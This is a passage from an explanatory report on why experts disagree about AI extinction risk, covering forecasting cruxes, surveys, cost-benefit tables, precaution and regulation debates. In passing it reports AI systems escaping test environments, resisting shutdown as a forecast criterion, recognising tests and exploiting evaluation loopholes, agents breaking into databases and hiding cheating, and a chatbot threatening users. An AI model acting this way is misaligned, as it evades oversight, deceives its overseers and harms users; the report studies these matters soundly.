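Blake thought there was a 15% chance that evaluators would find these abilities, and Yael thought 31.5%. The geometric mean of their odds gives a combined estimate of 22%. The expected gap is therefore 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, roughly one point less than before. On the logarithmic measure that Rosenberg and colleagues prefer, answering the question would remove 5.35% of the disagreement.

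A "yes" would move Blake and Yael further apart, because it would alarm Yael much more than Blake. They would move closer only if the evaluators found nothing and Yael became less worried. The median sceptic was more responsive than Blake and would have gone from 0.1% to 1%, but thought a "yes" so unlikely that this hardly affected the average.

The concerned also disagreed among themselves about what a "yes" would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous systems were arriving sooner than expected. Others would be reassured that somebody was testing AI systems well enough to catch these abilities in time. A sceptic called James pointed out that a system could lead to a "yes" even if it barely had these abilities and hadn't harmed anyone.

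### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute also tried a more systematic way to find cruxes. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. The interviewers asked each person for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then for an event with at least a 10% chance of happening that would substantially change that estimate. They could then assume that the event had happened and ask what else would matter. The answers form a tree, in which each branch is a possible course of events with its own estimate of the extinction risk.

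For example, someone might first ask whether AI systems will have seriously restricted people's lives by 2030. One of the study's questions made this checkable by counting it as a "yes" if, among other things, AI systems in some country froze the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year, or prevented at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. If that happened, a later branch might cover whether the developers had managed to disable a power-seeking system.

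The interviews produced 75 questions about possible future events. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view of the risk. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

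A question can be nine times as informative as another and still provide little information. The best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and the authorities responding ineffectively, provided 6.3% of the information that a crystal ball would, compared with 0.28% for the best of the popular questions. The comparison wasn't very demanding, since people may also choose questions on forecasting websites because the events interest them. Only eight raters took part, all making quick guesses about how they would react in the future, so the ratio could easily be quite different in a larger study.

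The method also took a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest shortening the interviews or using language models for parts of it. A simpler version could help two people who disagree, even without calculations. Each could name an event that would change their mind, say how likely it is, and say what they would want to know next if it happened.

### Whether sceptical experts know the arguments

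If the sceptics are simply unfamiliar with the case for concern, explaining it should help more than searching for cruxes. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about what they knew and believed, and found that their answers fell into two clusters. One cluster saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to agree that people could always turn off a system that behaved badly. The other saw future AI as an agent that people might not be able to control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

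Many of the experts knew little about AI safety research. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind many arguments that AI will seek power, or had only heard the name. Those who knew less about such ideas tended to be less worried. Among experts familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the other experts.

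Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. The data fit this explanation, but they also fit the selection effect from section 6, in which people who find the first arguments unconvincing stop reading. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was also weak, at −0.23, so each accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration are a counterexample, since they studied the arguments for weeks and hardly changed their estimates.

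Field also tested whether reading would change experts' minds. Each expert read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI misuse that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people got past this part of the survey, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It also didn't test the effect of a longer course of reading.

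About 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. The results are therefore a poor guide to how many experts hold each view, but they show how easily a survey question can hide the disagreement. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that those risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which is consistent because someone can think that a danger deserves attention and that other people exaggerate it.

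### Reconstructing the premises

Koçak and colleagues looked for the sources of disagreement in the podcast interviews described in section 1, so they did not need to recruit participants. Two language models separately broke each speaker's reasoning into premises, and a third compared their answers with the source and produced a final version. The models sorted the premises into five types: definitions, current facts, forecasts, claims about what causes what, and values.

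They then compared each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, 9,182 pairs in all. In 82% of the pairs, the conclusions directly contradicted each other. Koçak and colleagues used the models to look for where the reasoning conflicted and to identify which of these conflicts would remain if the two speakers resolved the others. They call these remaining conflicts the roots of the disagreement.

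About 40% of the roots were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about values. Causes and forecasts made up only 29% and 11% of the premises, while current facts made up 39%. So the speakers mostly agreed about what AI systems could already do, and that extinction would be terrible, but disagreed about what would happen next and why. Pessimists feared that dangerous aims would emerge in systems that nobody fully understood, while optimists expected engineers to design systems without such aims.

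The method's results vary by subject. In arguments about AI companions, values accounted for about a third of the disagreement, because speakers differed over whether a relationship with a machine could count as real. That debate had far fewer arguments, though, and the difference from what its premises would predict could be due to chance.

These findings call for caution because guests on one podcast don't represent everyone who has a view on AI, and what people say in public may not be why they believe it. About three quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise that the models had to infer. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the reconstructed arguments and had no objection to 196. This is reassuring about the reconstructions, but finding the root of a conflict between two arguments is harder than reconstructing either one.

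Koçak and colleagues suggest that evidence can gradually settle disagreements about forecasts, and that research can narrow disagreements about causes. The 2023 collaboration reached a similar diagnosis, but its findings give less reason to expect agreement soon. A forecast about the next century can be tested in principle, but events before 2030 may provide very little evidence about it.

### Where the leading cruxes stand in late 2026

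The METR question remains open until the end of 2030 unless an evaluator reports a positive finding that meets all its conditions. AI systems must be able to make detailed, workable plans for copying themselves without direct human help, obtain the resources they need, and resist attempts to shut them down outside a controlled environment. The evaluator must demonstrate this in the real world or in a close simulation. If evaluators disagree, a panel will decide what most of them believe.

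AI systems have sometimes reached outside the test environments meant to contain them, but these incidents show at most part of what a "yes" requires. A system might escape from a test but be unable to pay for its own computers, or write a good plan for copying itself but be unable to survive a determined effort to remove it. It therefore makes sense to treat the question as unresolved in December 2026. Anyone claiming a "yes" should cite an evaluator's published conclusion on all three abilities instead of a list of incidents.

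Most of the expected narrowing of the gap between the groups depends on a "no", which can't become final before the deadline. Until then, each year without a positive finding should make the concerned group slightly less worried, if they meant what they said in 2023. They could reasonably object if evaluators had stopped running the relevant tests, because the lack of a positive finding would then not be reassuring.

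Participants in the study also forecast whether AI would be responsible for solving one of several famous mathematical problems by 2030. In 2023 the median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%, but neither group expected the outcome to change their estimates of the risk much. The median sceptic expected to put the risk at 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't. The median concerned participant expected to put the risk at 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't, so the concerned group expected to find such a major advance mildly reassuring, if anything.

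It is hard to tell whether either group has changed its mind since 2023. The newer expert forecasts in section 6 came from a different panel and assumed particular speeds of AI progress, so they can't show how these 22 people have reacted to three years of rapid change. The question about superforecasters' opinions depends on a survey in 2030. Asking the same participants again before then would show whether they have updated the way they said they would.

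## Acting while the disagreement stands

Governments and companies have to decide what to do about AI before anyone can settle the questions that divide the two sides. They don't always need to know whose estimate of the risk is right. If a measure is worth taking on both the sceptics' estimate and the concerned side's, both sides can support it while they still disagree.

### What a tenth of the risk is worth

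Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk that AI kills everyone in the United States, which has roughly 330 million people. When American regulators weigh the cost of a safety rule, they value each death it prevents at around $10 million. That figure reflects what people will pay to reduce small risks. If a million people would each pay $10 for a device that saves one of them on average, they value preventing one death at $10 million. At that price the whole population comes to $3.3 quadrillion, and the measure is worth

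0.1 × risk × $3.3 quadrillion

The table applies this to the experts' and superforecasters' medians from the 2022 tournament, the median sceptic's final estimate from the 2023 collaboration, and a much lower figure that some sceptics would prefer:

| Estimated risk | Value of the measure | Value per person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | $9.9 trillion | $30,000 |
| 0.38% | $1.3 trillion | $3,800 |
| 0.12% | $400 billion | $1,200 |
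| One in a million | $330 million | $1 |

(The 0.12% includes collapses from which humanity never recovers, which the calculation treats as if everybody died.)

The highest value is 30,000 times the lowest. But two people who differ only in their risk estimates will disagree about a measure only if its cost falls between their two values. Someone who puts the risk at 3% and someone who puts it at 0.12% should both accept a measure that costs $50 billion and reject one that costs $20 trillion, but they will disagree about one that costs $2 trillion.

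It is often easier to start from the cost of a measure and work out the risk at which it breaks even. That risk is about 1 in 33,000 for a measure costing $10 billion and about 1 in 330 for one costing $1 trillion. A sceptic who rejects the $10 billion measure because the risk is too small must therefore believe the risk is below 1 in 33,000, which is a much stronger claim than that extinction is unlikely.

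The method stops making sense for large risks, because its price comes from small ones. At the concerned participants' estimate of 20%, the measure would be worth $66 trillion, or $200,000 for every American, which is more than most of them could pay.

### What the calculation leaves out

The assumption that the measure removes a tenth of the risk is also a guess. If it removes only a hundredth, every value in the table falls by a factor of ten. To estimate the measure's effect, we need to know what would happen without it. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that this is simple for asteroids, where the alternative is to let the asteroid hit. It is much harder for AI, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. Anyone who puts the risk at 3% has already assumed something about how much of this work people will do.

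The table also doesn't adjust for timing. The estimates cover the whole period to 2100, and economists usually give later benefits less weight. With a discount rate of 3% a year, preventing a death fifty years from now is worth less than a quarter as much as preventing one today, so $9.9 trillion becomes about $2.3 trillion. Some people object to valuing a life less because the death would come later. Counting people in other countries, or people not yet born, would raise the values again.

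A measure that slows AI also delays its benefits. If AI could help doctors save another 100,000 Americans a year, each year of delay would cost $1 trillion by the same arithmetic. That is most of the measure's value at 0.38%, and two and a half times its value at 0.12%.

Finally, the measure may create risks of its own, which can decide the question for a sceptic even if they hardly matter to someone more concerned. Suppose that enforcing a worldwide halt to AI development raises the chance of a nuclear war that ends humanity by 0.05 percentage points. If the risk from AI is 3%, the halt removes 0.3 points of it and is still clearly worthwhile. If the risk is 0.12%, the halt removes only 0.012 points and makes extinction more likely overall.

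### "Big bang, low bar"

The break-even risk falls as the stakes rise, so a danger that could kill everyone deserves attention at a much lower probability than one that could kill a few people. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) makes this a general principle of public debate. Emergency rooms already follow it, treating many people for heart attacks they turn out not to have. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake.

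Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals in its booster rockets, had predicted such a failure six months earlier. The evening before the launch, with freezing weather on the way, they argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, but overruled their engineers after NASA officials objected. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while NASA engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put the risk at about 1 in 100.

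Price acknowledges that the cases differ. The engineers had designed the part that failed, and NASA had procedures for hearing their warning, while nobody has comparable authority over AI. The stakes for AI are also far higher, with eight billion people at risk instead of a crew of seven. These differences weaken the comparison as evidence that the AI warnings are right. The engineers could point to a particular seal and a weather forecast, and people remember their warning because it came true. A fair test would also count the launches that went well despite an engineer's objection.

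Price suggests using the safety record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. But it isn't clear what corresponds to a flight in AI development. If it is a year, the limit is 1 in 100,000 per century. If it is the release of a new system, the limit per century depends on how many systems companies release.

The principle also puts a heavier burden of proof on people who dismiss a danger than on those who take it seriously. Price adds that experts who dismiss the danger should ask how likely they are to be wrong, and whether that chance is small enough given the stakes. That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't determine which measures a government should take.

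### When tiny probabilities take over

The break-even calculation uses expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The rule is useful because it lets us compare different dangers on one scale and notice the ones that people neglect. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject its use for extinction by AI, accept it for pandemics in their October 2026 essay *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*. They cite a 2019 report that warned of a respiratory disease killing 50 to 80 million people and put the cost of preparing at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. At $2 each, that is about $16 billion a year worldwide. Even if we value a life at only $100,000, a 1% yearly chance of 50 million deaths is an expected loss of $50 billion a year. Preparation would pay for itself if it prevented a third of the deaths.

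The main objection is that large enough stakes can outweigh any doubt. Suppose a stranger asks for your wallet and promises you a reward tomorrow. You put the chance that they will deliver at one in a trillion. The stranger then promises a reward worth ten trillion times as much as the wallet. If you simply multiply the chance by the reward, you should hand over the wallet, and do the same for anyone else who names a big enough number. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness makes it worth believing in God.

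Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar danger in arguments that count all the people who might ever be born, because even a tiny risk of extinction then outweighs everything else. Their criticism is fair against someone who would demand the same sacrifices at a risk of one in a trillion as at one in ten. But it doesn't apply to the table above, which leaves out future generations and puts the measure's value at only $1 per person when the risk is one in a million. Price similarly replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. People insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than 3%.

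The sceptic can answer that a figure of 3% means nothing if nobody can justify it. Suppose we give that objection a lot of weight, allowing only a 1% chance that 3% is right and treating the risk as zero otherwise. The risk is then 0.03%, and the measure is still worth about $99 billion. A determined sceptic would reject this step as well, since the 1% is invented too. The disagreement is then about whether a guess counts as evidence, and calling the argument a Pascal's mugging doesn't help to answer that.

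### Deciding without an agreed probability

The precautionary principle does not rely on probability estimates. In its strong form, it requires people to hold back from anything that might cause an irreversible catastrophe until somebody shows that it is safe. This is most convincing for extinction, since nobody can correct the mistake afterwards. But holding back may also be dangerous. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the possible consequences of error for a proposed treaty to halt advanced AI. Humanity dies out if countries wrongly refuse to sign, whereas countries that wrongly halt lose economic, military, scientific and medical benefits and risk falling behind those that ignore the treaty. Extinction is worse, so a government that looked only at the worst outcome would sign. It would sign even if the risk were one in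 a trillion, which is Pascal's mugging again.

Another approach is to look for a policy that does tolerably well whichever estimate is right. It is meant for what its developers call deep uncertainty, in which people can list plausible futures but can't rank them by likelihood, or know only that they don't know. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that in such conditions advice based on predictions can undermine trust. Instead of relying on predictions, analysts test each policy against many possible futures and look for the ones in which it fails.

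Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, describe an early application to climate policy. The analysts compared a carbon tax with a combination of the tax and subsidies for efficient technology, using 1,611 sets of assumptions about the economy and the climate. The combination was better if there was at least a moderate chance of severe climate damage and at least a moderate chance that standard economic assumptions about how people adopt technology don't hold. So the analysts didn't need a precise probability for either.

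A forum post, *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai*, proposes using these methods for AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend a strategy similar in spirit for the United States. It aims to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race to advanced AI or slow it down.

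For a simple illustration, compare a testing scheme that costs $10 billion and removes a tenth of the risk with a long halt that costs $5 trillion and removes half. The table shows each policy's net gain over doing nothing, with lives valued as before:

| Policy | Risk is 3% | Risk is 0.12% | Risk is one in a million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing scheme | +$9.9 trillion | +$390 billion | −$10 billion |
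| Long halt | +$44.5 trillion | −$3 trillion | −$5 trillion |

Someone who wants to keep their largest possible regret as small as possible should choose the halt. If the risk is 3%, choosing the testing scheme over the halt gives up almost $35 trillion, far more than the halt could lose in the other columns. The scheme looks robust because it gains a lot if the risk is high and loses little if it is low, and the same person should choose it if we delete the 3% column because we find that figure implausible.

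So the result depends on which estimates the analyst thinks are worth including, and that choice looks like a judgement of probability. Mogensen and Thorstad raise this objection and suggest that it may have an answer. They also ask why anyone should settle for a policy that is good enough instead of looking for the most robust one. Their suggested defence compares the choice to approval voting, in which voters approve every candidate they find acceptable. The matching rule for policies is to pick the one that would do well enough in the most possible futures. That is a reasonable way to choose, but the analyst still has to decide which futures to count.

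### Commitments triggered by warning signs

People can also agree now on what they will do if something specific happens. A company might promise to stop training a model if tests show that it could help a beginner make a biological weapon. By Bengio and colleagues' count, 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 to manage risks as their models become more capable. Most of these efforts are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of the practices by law.

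Such a commitment is attractive because its expected cost to a sceptic is low. Suppose a halt would cost $5 trillion and begin only if evaluators found that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. In 2023, the median sceptic put the chance of that finding by the end of 2030 at 1%, which makes the expected cost of the promise $50 billion, compared with $5 trillion for an immediate halt. The median concerned participant put the chance at 25% and would see the same promise as substantial protection.

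A policy that waits for a warning protects nobody if the warning never comes or comes too late. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that regulators also have the capacity to act early, expand their response and adjust it as conditions change.

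The two sides may disagree about whether a warning sign has appeared. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, from November 2026, describes an incident in which AI agents broke into outside databases and covered up their cheating. It attributes the behaviour to impossible tasks, training that had rewarded undetected cheating, a poorly secured test environment and safeguards that OpenAI had deliberately turned off. This incident would have counted if the agreed trigger had been "an AI system breaks into outside computers", but not if the trigger had also required the system's normal safeguards to be running. The two sides need to agree on the wording beforehand, because afterwards each will prefer the wording that supports its view.

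### What a government owes the people it restricts

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government owes the people it restricts an explanation they could reasonably accept (Section 1), even if the policy has a high expected value. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they conclude that the burden of evidence falls on those who want the restriction. Those people have to show that the risk estimates aren't too high, while their opponents don't have to show that the estimates aren't too low.

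They republished the essay in October 2026 because talk of p(doom) was influencing policy more than ever and they thought the estimates were no more rigorous than before. They still want governments to act, but with policies that help even if the risk is negligible. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommend reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies.

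Price and Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on opposite sides, but their positions are partly compatible. Price is discussing whether to take a danger seriously, while Narayanan and Kapoor are discussing whether to restrict people because of it. A government could investigate a danger on weak evidence and still require strong evidence before it bans anything. The positions conflict if only a ban could prevent the disaster and the ban would have to come before strong evidence was available.

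The principle also seems to protect the people exposed to the danger. If a company builds something that might kill its neighbours, a state that allows it owes the neighbours an explanation too. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that almost any activity exposes somebody to a speculative danger, so freedom has to be the default. That is a good answer for a researcher who publishes a small model, but it is less convincing for a company whose own executives see a serious chance that their technology will end in catastrophe.

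Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, defended the use of probabilities in policy. People who refuse to give numbers still say that a risk is "negligible" or "not urgent", and listeners interpret such words very differently. Numbers also make it easier to see how opinion changes. In December 2021, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. By the end of January it was 45%, and on 11 February it jumped to 70%, while some newspapers were still predicting no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. This forecast of a single event was useful, but it comes from politics, where Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasting works.

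Another of Hickman's examples supports the case better, though she didn't intend it to. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and sees a 1% chance of a cyberattack that would raise this estimate to 1 in 1,000. Those numbers are inconsistent, because by the averaging rule from section 7, a 1% chance of later believing 1 in 1,000 means today's estimate should be at least 1 in 100,000. Nobody could have caught the mistake if the sceptic had only called the risk negligible.

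A reader of the essay made the simpler objection that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident in their claim that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to *increase* the risk. The reader accepted that policies should help even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* likewise rejects the idea that governments can put "speculative" risks in a separate category and give them lower priority.

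These replies don't refute the argument from legitimacy, which doesn't depend on knowing that the risk is low, just as a court can acquit someone without being confident that they are innocent. But they do refute the further claim that restrictions would make extinction more likely, unless someone supports it with the kind of evidence Narayanan and Kapoor demand from the other side.

### Whether to wait for evidence

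People also disagree about how much evidence governments need before they regulate AI. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a safety bill for the most powerful AI models and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. That year, seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments should require a high standard of evidence for the risks before adopting policies that are hard to reverse.

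Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that such a standard can prevent the evidence from appearing. Companies know the most about their own systems and have reasons to keep quiet. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and a good record can mislead researchers. *Challenger* had completed nine flights before the one that killed its crew. At a risk of 1 in 100 per launch, a shuttle has a 91% chance of surviving nine launches, so that record did little to show whether the engineers or the managers were right.

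Casper and colleagues also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more evidence to delay regulation, and that five of the seventeen researchers had ties to AI businesses that the article didn't disclose. The undisclosed ties are a fair reason to read the article more carefully. The historical comparison is weaker, because by the mid-1960s researchers had strong evidence that smoking causes cancer, and the industry was denying it. Nobody has evidence of that kind about extinction by AI, so a person can ask for more without denying what is already known.

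Casper and colleagues' most useful suggestion is to separate two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing information. They list 15 aims for process rules, including registering powerful models with the government, reporting serious incidents, letting outsiders assess the risks and protecting whistleblowers.

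Critics might object that such rules are a burden and could lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that the leading companies have already promised to do many of the things the rules require. They add that if the reports persuade politicians to go further, evidence-based policy is working as it should. Reporting rules can still be expensive for a small developer, which is one reason to apply them only to the most costly systems.

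There is now a good deal of agreement on this point. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for more transparency from leading developers and for reporting that generates evidence. Casper, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, the first author of the 2024 article, helped write Bengio and colleagues' report, and Narayanan was an adviser. That report makes no policy recommendations, which probably made it easier for people with such different views to work on it together.

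Incident reports could also help with the disagreement in section 4 over how well people would contain a serious AI failure. A public record would show how often companies catch such failures early and how quickly they fix them. It would be less useful for judging a system capable enough to hide its failures, which is the case the concerned worry about most.

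## How the argument turns into dismissal

Many public arguments about existential risk end with each side calling the other foolish, frightened or dishonest. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade (see section 1). His post drew about 37 million views.

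People soon began arguing about Coxon himself. Some called him an entry-level employee or a Democratic operative. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, defended him. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, pointed out that Coxon had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and could probably report what many people there believed. But Marcus saw less reason to think they understood how the world works outside their technical field. Coxon's testimony is good evidence of what his colleagues fear, but much weaker evidence that their fears are justified.

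The claim also changed as it spread. The Irish Times reported a more than 10% chance that all humans would be dead by the 2030 football World Cup, which combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger's post correctly and then made the same mistake. If the yearly risk stayed constant, a 10% risk over ten years would be only about 4% by that World Cup. Some readers therefore laughed at or panicked about a forecast that neither man had made.

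### How disagreement becomes distrust

When nobody can check a claim, listeners have to decide how far to trust the speaker. Shendruk complains that an expert's p(doom) rests on reputation instead of data. Senator Bernie Sanders, citing Geoffrey Hinton, told the BBC that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves give such warnings. The science writer Philip Ball replied in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that Hinton, despite his Nobel prize, also makes claims about AI and consciousness that dismay cognitive scientists. Ball's point about Hinton's authority is fair, but a reader of this exchange learns nothing about what an AI system might do.

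Each side then asks the other for proof. Section 8 described the principled reasons for putting the burden of proof on one side or the other. The burden soon stops mattering when a claim can be tested, because evidence arrives, but in an argument about extinction whoever carries it loses. Marcus asks how a superintelligent machine that wanted to take over would kill every last person, and says he has never seen people worried about AI answer this with any sophistication. Scott Alexander asks sceptics for a good reason to think that AI will stop improving before it passes human ability. Both questions are reasonable, but nobody can answer either conclusively.

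The demand for a scenario is especially hard to satisfy. Coxon admitted that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*. Critics can say that he has no argument if he gives no details, and that his story is unlikely to come true if he gives many. The second objection is correct, because every added detail makes a story less probable (Section 4). Similarly, when a sceptic explains how people would contain a dangerous system, the concerned can object that the plan has too many steps that could fail.

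Continued disagreement can then destroy trust even if both people are reasoning well. Suppose Ruth is 95% sure of her answer to a yes-or-no question about AI. She thinks there is an 80% chance that Sam is a reliable judge who gets such questions right nine times in ten. Otherwise, she thinks, he does no better than a coin. Sam disagrees with her. If he is reliable, the chance of this was

0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 14%

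and if he is unreliable, it was 50%. Ruth's confidence that Sam is reliable should therefore fall from 80% to 53%. If he also disagrees with her on a second and a third question, each unrelated to the others and each as clear to her as the first, it falls to 24% and then to 8%. His opinion also loses its influence. His first disagreement lowers her confidence in her own answer from 95% to 81%, but the third lowers it only from 95% to 93%.

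Sam may be doing the same calculation about Ruth. In most subjects, they would soon learn the answers to some of their questions. If the first answer had shown Sam was right, Ruth's confidence in him would have risen to 88% instead of falling. When people argue about extinction, they get no such correction, so each can conclude that the other is a poor judge without learning anything new about the danger.

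The numbers here are invented, and the calculation shows only how distrust could grow. Research supports some parts of the process. In the studies in sections 6 and 7, even careful, well-informed people hardly moved towards each other. Karger and colleagues suspected that people look more freely for evidence on their own side when no result can prove them wrong, but they did not test this directly. The final step, from thinking that someone is unreliable to thinking that they are stupid or corrupt, is mostly conjecture in this debate. Psychologists have found in other disputes that people readily see bias in those who disagree with them. But the participants in the 2023 collaboration could describe each other's arguments fairly after eight weeks of disagreement, so contempt isn't inevitable.

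### What sceptics say about the concerned

Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, accepts that today's systems are very capable. But he told Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, that extinction by AI is a "made-up risk" that people fear mainly because of science fiction. He couldn't rule it out, but compared it to aliens landing tomorrow.

Stories can make a danger feel more likely than it is. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* traces the fear of AI to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which mass-produced workers rebel and wipe out humanity. Čapek had no evidence about modern AI, so his play is no reason either to fear it or to dismiss the fear. People also wrote stories about flying to the Moon before anybody went. Kaplan's comparison with aliens is more useful, because one can reply that nobody is spending hundreds of billions of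 dollars to bring aliens here.

Campaigners often give a worse reply. ControlAI's *Handling Common Reactions*, a guide for people who want to warn others about AI, suggests mentioning technologies that experts once thought impossible or useless. One of its examples is a 1943 prediction by Thomas Watson of IBM that the world would need only about five computers, but there is no good evidence that Watson said this. Even if he did, one sceptic's mistake is little evidence that other sceptics are wrong, and the same is true of prophets (Section 3).

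Another complaint is that predictions of doom are unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could count against them. Shendruk compares them to religious prophecies of the end of the world, all of which have failed so far. Valentine (2025) makes a milder version of the complaint in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, posted on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI write. Valentine compares talk of AI doom to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but is really a loop, and proposes that people seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels about the same as it did in 2025. Valentine admits not knowing how to define that precisely.

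The complaint is fair when it applies to someone who would be equally alarmed whatever happened. But survival is only weak evidence against a low probability of extinction. Suppose one person gives extinction within ten years a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%. Survival is 90% likely on the first estimate and 99.9% likely on the second, so if humanity survives, the evidence favours the second person by a factor of only 1.1. Anyone who thought the two equally likely to be right should now favour the second by 53% to 47%. If the first person had instead been 95% sure of extinction, survival would favour the second by a factor of about 20.

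Asking for predictions about earlier events is fairer, and some people who worry about these risks make such predictions. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He also gives a 50% chance that within ten years of AI reaching that level, people would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Observers could check the jobs forecast, though they might argue about what counts as 90% of jobs. If such AI doesn't exist by 2028, that will be weak evidence against Alexander, since he thought it probably wouldn't.

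Sceptics also say the warnings are marketing. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told Gulf News that the scenarios appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking" and help the companies recruit. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that the warnings might be, at least in part, a marketing strategy for some people. Ball thinks Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but suggests that alarm can still help sell the technology, because a technology that could end civilisation must be very powerful.

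A warning can be honest and still help the company whose employee gives it. Marcus believes both that people at these companies really are frightened and that a decade of such talk has made the companies richer. Coxon's resignation is some evidence that he meant what he said. He also claimed that many executives tone down their fears for the press. Outsiders can't easily check this, but it is the opposite of what the marketing theory predicts. People also have financial reasons to play down the danger. In *Will AI Kill You?*, the journalist Jesse Singal responds to a newspaper column that held up Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, as an example of calm. Singal points out that Huang has more reason than anyone to oppose a panic. Knowing someone's interests helps us decide how far to take their word, but not whether an argument that anyone can read is sound.

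### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

The most common complaint in September 2026 was probably that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. Ball lists fraud, sexual images of children, copyright violations and political deepfakes. He cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, who thinks claims about existential threats may create a convenient smokescreen, whether or not anyone intends it. Korman (2026) goes further in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, arguing that AI companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" is making ordinary security problems worse.

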